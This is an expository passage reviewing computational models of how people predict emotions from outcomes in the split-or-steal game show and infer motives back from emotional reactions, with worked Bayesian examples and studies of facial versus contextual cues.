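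### From a choice to a predicted emotion

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how people predict what a contestant will feel. It draws on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how a person evaluates an event in light of what she wanted and expected. On this theory, winning £5,000 could please a contestant who expected nothing and disappoint one who expected £10,000.

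The model starts by inferring a player's motives from her choice. It gives each outcome a utility of

$$w_M\,v(\text{money}-\text{expected money}) - w_A\,v(\text{amount ahead}) - w_D\,v(\text{amount behind})$$

where the three *w*s are the player's weights on money, on not taking more than her share and on not getting less than it. The function *v* is a kind of logarithm, so each extra pound counts for less than the one before. "Expected money" is what she thought she would win before she learned the size of the jackpot.

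Reputation adds three more weights. A simulated player predicts what viewers would infer about her *w*s if she split or stole, and she prefers the choice that makes her look less greedy and more concerned about equality. The model averages her utility over what she thinks her opponent will do and applies the Boltzmann rule. From her choice, it then uses Bayes' rule to infer probabilities for her six weights and her belief about her opponent.

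People who saw only a player's choice made inferences similar to the model's. They thought that a player who split cared less about money, was more bothered by taking an unfair share, and was less bothered by getting less than the opponent. Both they and the model also inferred that players who split expected their opponents to split. Real contestants may not think this way, since van den Assem and colleagues found little evidence that contestants were more likely to split with opponents who seemed likely to split.

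Next, the model compares the result with what the player expected and with what else could have happened. If the teacher steals and the postman splits, the comparisons in pounds are

| | Her money | Her lead over the postman |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| What she expected from stealing | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| If he had stolen | £0 | £0 |
| If she had split | £5,000 | £0 |

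Her weights determine how much each comparison matters to her. The last column affects her only if she minds being ahead. In that case, the bottom row shows that she could have avoided her entire lead, which is a plausible reason to feel guilty. The full model calculates 19 such appraisals, including some about her reputation.

Finally, the model converts appraisals into the strength of 20 emotions, including guilt, envy, relief and joy. To learn these conversions, Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 people a photograph of a player, the jackpot and both players' choices, and asked how strongly the player would feel each emotion. They then fitted weights from appraisals to emotions, using a method that pushes most weights to zero. Gratitude, for example, was stronger when a player won more than she expected and when her opponent could have taken advantage of her but didn't.

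### How closely the model matches observers

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model against predictions from another 1,512 people. This time each player came with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councillor about to run for higher office. The researchers measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 if the model's predictions match people's exactly and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if the model's are consistently too high or too low.

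| Model | Agreement on emotions | Agreement on how a described player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Doesn't update motives after seeing the choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Predicts emotions from money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The money-only model did poorly on guilt, envy, gratitude and respect, as one would expect, but also on joy. For a given jackpot, observers predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half as for one who stole and took everything. However, the model used only two appraisals, the money won and how it compared with expectations. It left out both the social motives and comparisons with what might have happened. If those comparisons matter, the gap of 0.191 overstates what the social motives contribute by themselves.

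The last column is more directly relevant to inferring values. A reaction can be evidence of someone's motives only if people with different motives react differently to the same result. Observers thought the engineer was more averse than the councillor to being taken advantage of, even when both had split. The observers and the model both predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if the opponent stole. An agreement of 0.439 is modest, though observers also disagreed with each other about how the players would differ.

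One group rated the players' motives and another rated their emotions, but both saw the same photographs and job descriptions, so they may have applied the same stereotype of, say, an engineer. Houlihan and colleagues say that they modelled people's theory of emotion and didn't test whether it is accurate.

### From a reaction back to a value

A program that wants to know what the teacher values has to reason from her reaction to her motives, which psychologists call reverse appraisal. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write the inference as

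$$P(b,d\mid x,o)\;\propto\;P(b,d)\sum_e P(x\mid e)\,P(e\mid b,d,o)$$

Here *b* and *d* are the person's beliefs and desires, *o* is the outcome, *x* is her expression and *e* is the emotion behind it. The last term is the appraisal, the chance that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel *e* after that outcome. Nobody can observe *e* directly, so the formula sums over all the emotions that could have produced the expression.

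Suppose the teacher has just taken the postman's half of the jackpot, and she looks at the floor and mouths "sorry". Based only on her choice to steal, the program gives a probability of 0.4 that she values equality and 0.6 that she cares only about money. It assumes that 60 per cent of players who value equality would feel guilty in her place, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. It also assumes that players look guilty 70 per cent of the time when they feel guilty and 20 per cent of the time when they don't.

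| Motive | Chance of looking guilty |
|---|---|
| Values equality | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
| Money only | 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25 |

Her expression is twice as likely if she values equality, so the probability that she does rises to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.50}{0.4\times0.50+0.6\times0.25}\approx0.57$$

If the program knew that she felt guilty, the probability would be 0.8. Either way, her reaction makes one motive more probable than the other, although the two were equally probable given her choice alone.

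The result depends on the assumed percentages. If players who feel no guilt put on a guilty face for the cameras 70 per cent of the time, the expression is equally likely under both motives, and the probability that she values equality stays at 0.4. Leaving out a motive also affects the result. Suppose half of the players in the money-only group also hate to look greedy, and 50 per cent of those would look guilty. The probability then rises only to 0.47, because concern for her reputation also explains her expression.

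People seem to reason roughly as the formula describes. Ong and colleagues report an experiment in which participants read about a woman who put white powder in a colleague's coffee, whether the colleague lived or died, and how the woman reacted. For example, a surprised face after a death suggests that she thought the powder was sugar. Predictions from a similar formula closely matched participants' judgements of what she had believed and whether she had meant harm, although the researchers assumed that participants recognised the emotion correctly.

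A program could take its percentages from a model like the one Houlihan and colleagues built. It would then infer the values that observers would attribute to the teacher, and repeat any mistakes those observers make. To learn how values actually relate to feelings, researchers would need players whose values and feelings were known in some other way. Even then, the teacher may feel guilty out of habit about something she doesn't think is wrong. Treating her guilt as a sign of what she values requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong proposed.

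### What contestants' faces reveal

In another study, *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions* (2022), Houlihan, Ong and colleagues used the contestants' actual reactions. They cut 88 silent five-second clips from the show, each of one player learning the result, and asked 93 people to guess what both players had chosen. The four possible outcomes were equally common, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People were right 36.6 per cent of the time, and nobody got more than 53 per cent.

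People were most accurate when both players had split, at 54.1 per cent. When both had stolen and lost the jackpot, people were right only 15.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. They most often thought these players had shared the money. On these clips, people who felt surer were more often wrong.

The researchers found a pattern in the errors. They asked 164 people to predict players' emotions from written results, and 135 to name the emotions in the clips. Their model matched the emotions people saw in each clip with the emotions people expected from each result. Its guesses agreed closely with those of the original 93 people, including their mistakes, at a concordance of 0.869. A model that assumed people know how players in each situation really look reached only 0.655.

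So people misread the clips mainly because they had the wrong idea of how players react, and a program that learned from those people how results relate to emotions would make the same mistakes. Houlihan and colleagues suggest that players may also have muted or exaggerated their expressions because they knew they were on television. If a player laughs after losing £10,000, a program might infer that she never much wanted the money.

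The task was harder in one respect than a program's would be, because a program would usually be given the result. But having the result creates a different problem.

### When the label repeats the situation

A program that learns from faces needs labels, and the people who supply them often know what has just happened. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) examined how much such people use the face. The study used 604 photographs of actors, each posing in response to a written scenario. Some people rated the emotions in the face alone, some in the scenario alone, and some in both together.

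People who were given both the face and the scenario mostly judged by the scenario. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.865 with ratings of the scenario alone, 0.840 with a formula that combined face and scenario, and 0.660 with ratings of the face alone.

This can make a program count the same evidence twice. Suppose an annotator has seen the teacher take everything, and labels her "guilty" because he thinks people feel guilty after stealing. He would have used the same label whatever her face showed, so the label adds no evidence about her motives. The program should therefore stay at 0.4, but if it treats the label as a correct report of her emotion, it will go to 0.8.

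The formula combining face and scenario matched people's judgements of happiness and amusement better than the scenario alone did, but it did worse for shame, embarrassment, pride and fear. Guilt wasn't among the 13 emotions, but shame and embarrassment are close to it, so faces may add least where the teacher's motives are in question.

People also differed in which cue they relied on. In a nationally representative sample, the scenario best predicted the judgements of 77 per cent of people, the combination of scenario and face 20 per cent, and the face 4 per cent. In an earlier sample, 18 per cent relied mainly on the face. When Goel and colleagues tested people again two weeks later, reliance on the scenario was moderately stable (a reliability of 0.59), but reliance on the face was not (0.37). A program therefore can't assume that two annotators mean the same thing by "guilty", or that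 one annotator will mean the same thing by it next month. Because the actors were posing, these results don't show how well people recognise real feelings.

*Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* directly tested how people infer preferences from expressions. In the study, 323 participants watched agents react to divisions of resources in an ultimatum game. They had to infer both what the agents wanted and how the agents weighed their own share against the other player's. A frown at an offer of three apples and seven oranges could mean that an agent wanted more apples or an even split. The study found an asymmetry between the two kinds of inference, so people who can infer someone's tastes may not be as good at inferring her concern for others.

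### Feelings before the choice

The 2023 model includes only emotions that players feel after the result. Its players choose nearly rationally, based on their preferences and beliefs. Houlihan and colleagues left out hope and fear because these concern events that haven't happened yet. The model therefore has no term for a feeling that changes the choice.

Such feelings may be common on the show, because contestants vote to remove one another in the rounds before the final. Van den Assem and colleagues found that finalists were significantly less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off, though not with someone who had lied to them. A finalist might value paying back a hostile vote, or might just be angry about it. The model's inputs don't include the votes, so it would explain her decision to steal as greed, distrust or fear of being left with nothing.

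Suppose the postman had voted against the teacher. She may value equality but have stolen because she was angry with him or afraid that he would steal. If she is equally likely to feel guilty in both cases, her guilt makes it more probable that she values equality but doesn't change the odds between anger and fear. The difference matters for a program that plays for her against a new opponent, because her anger at the postman is no reason to steal from a stranger, but her fear of being cheated might be.
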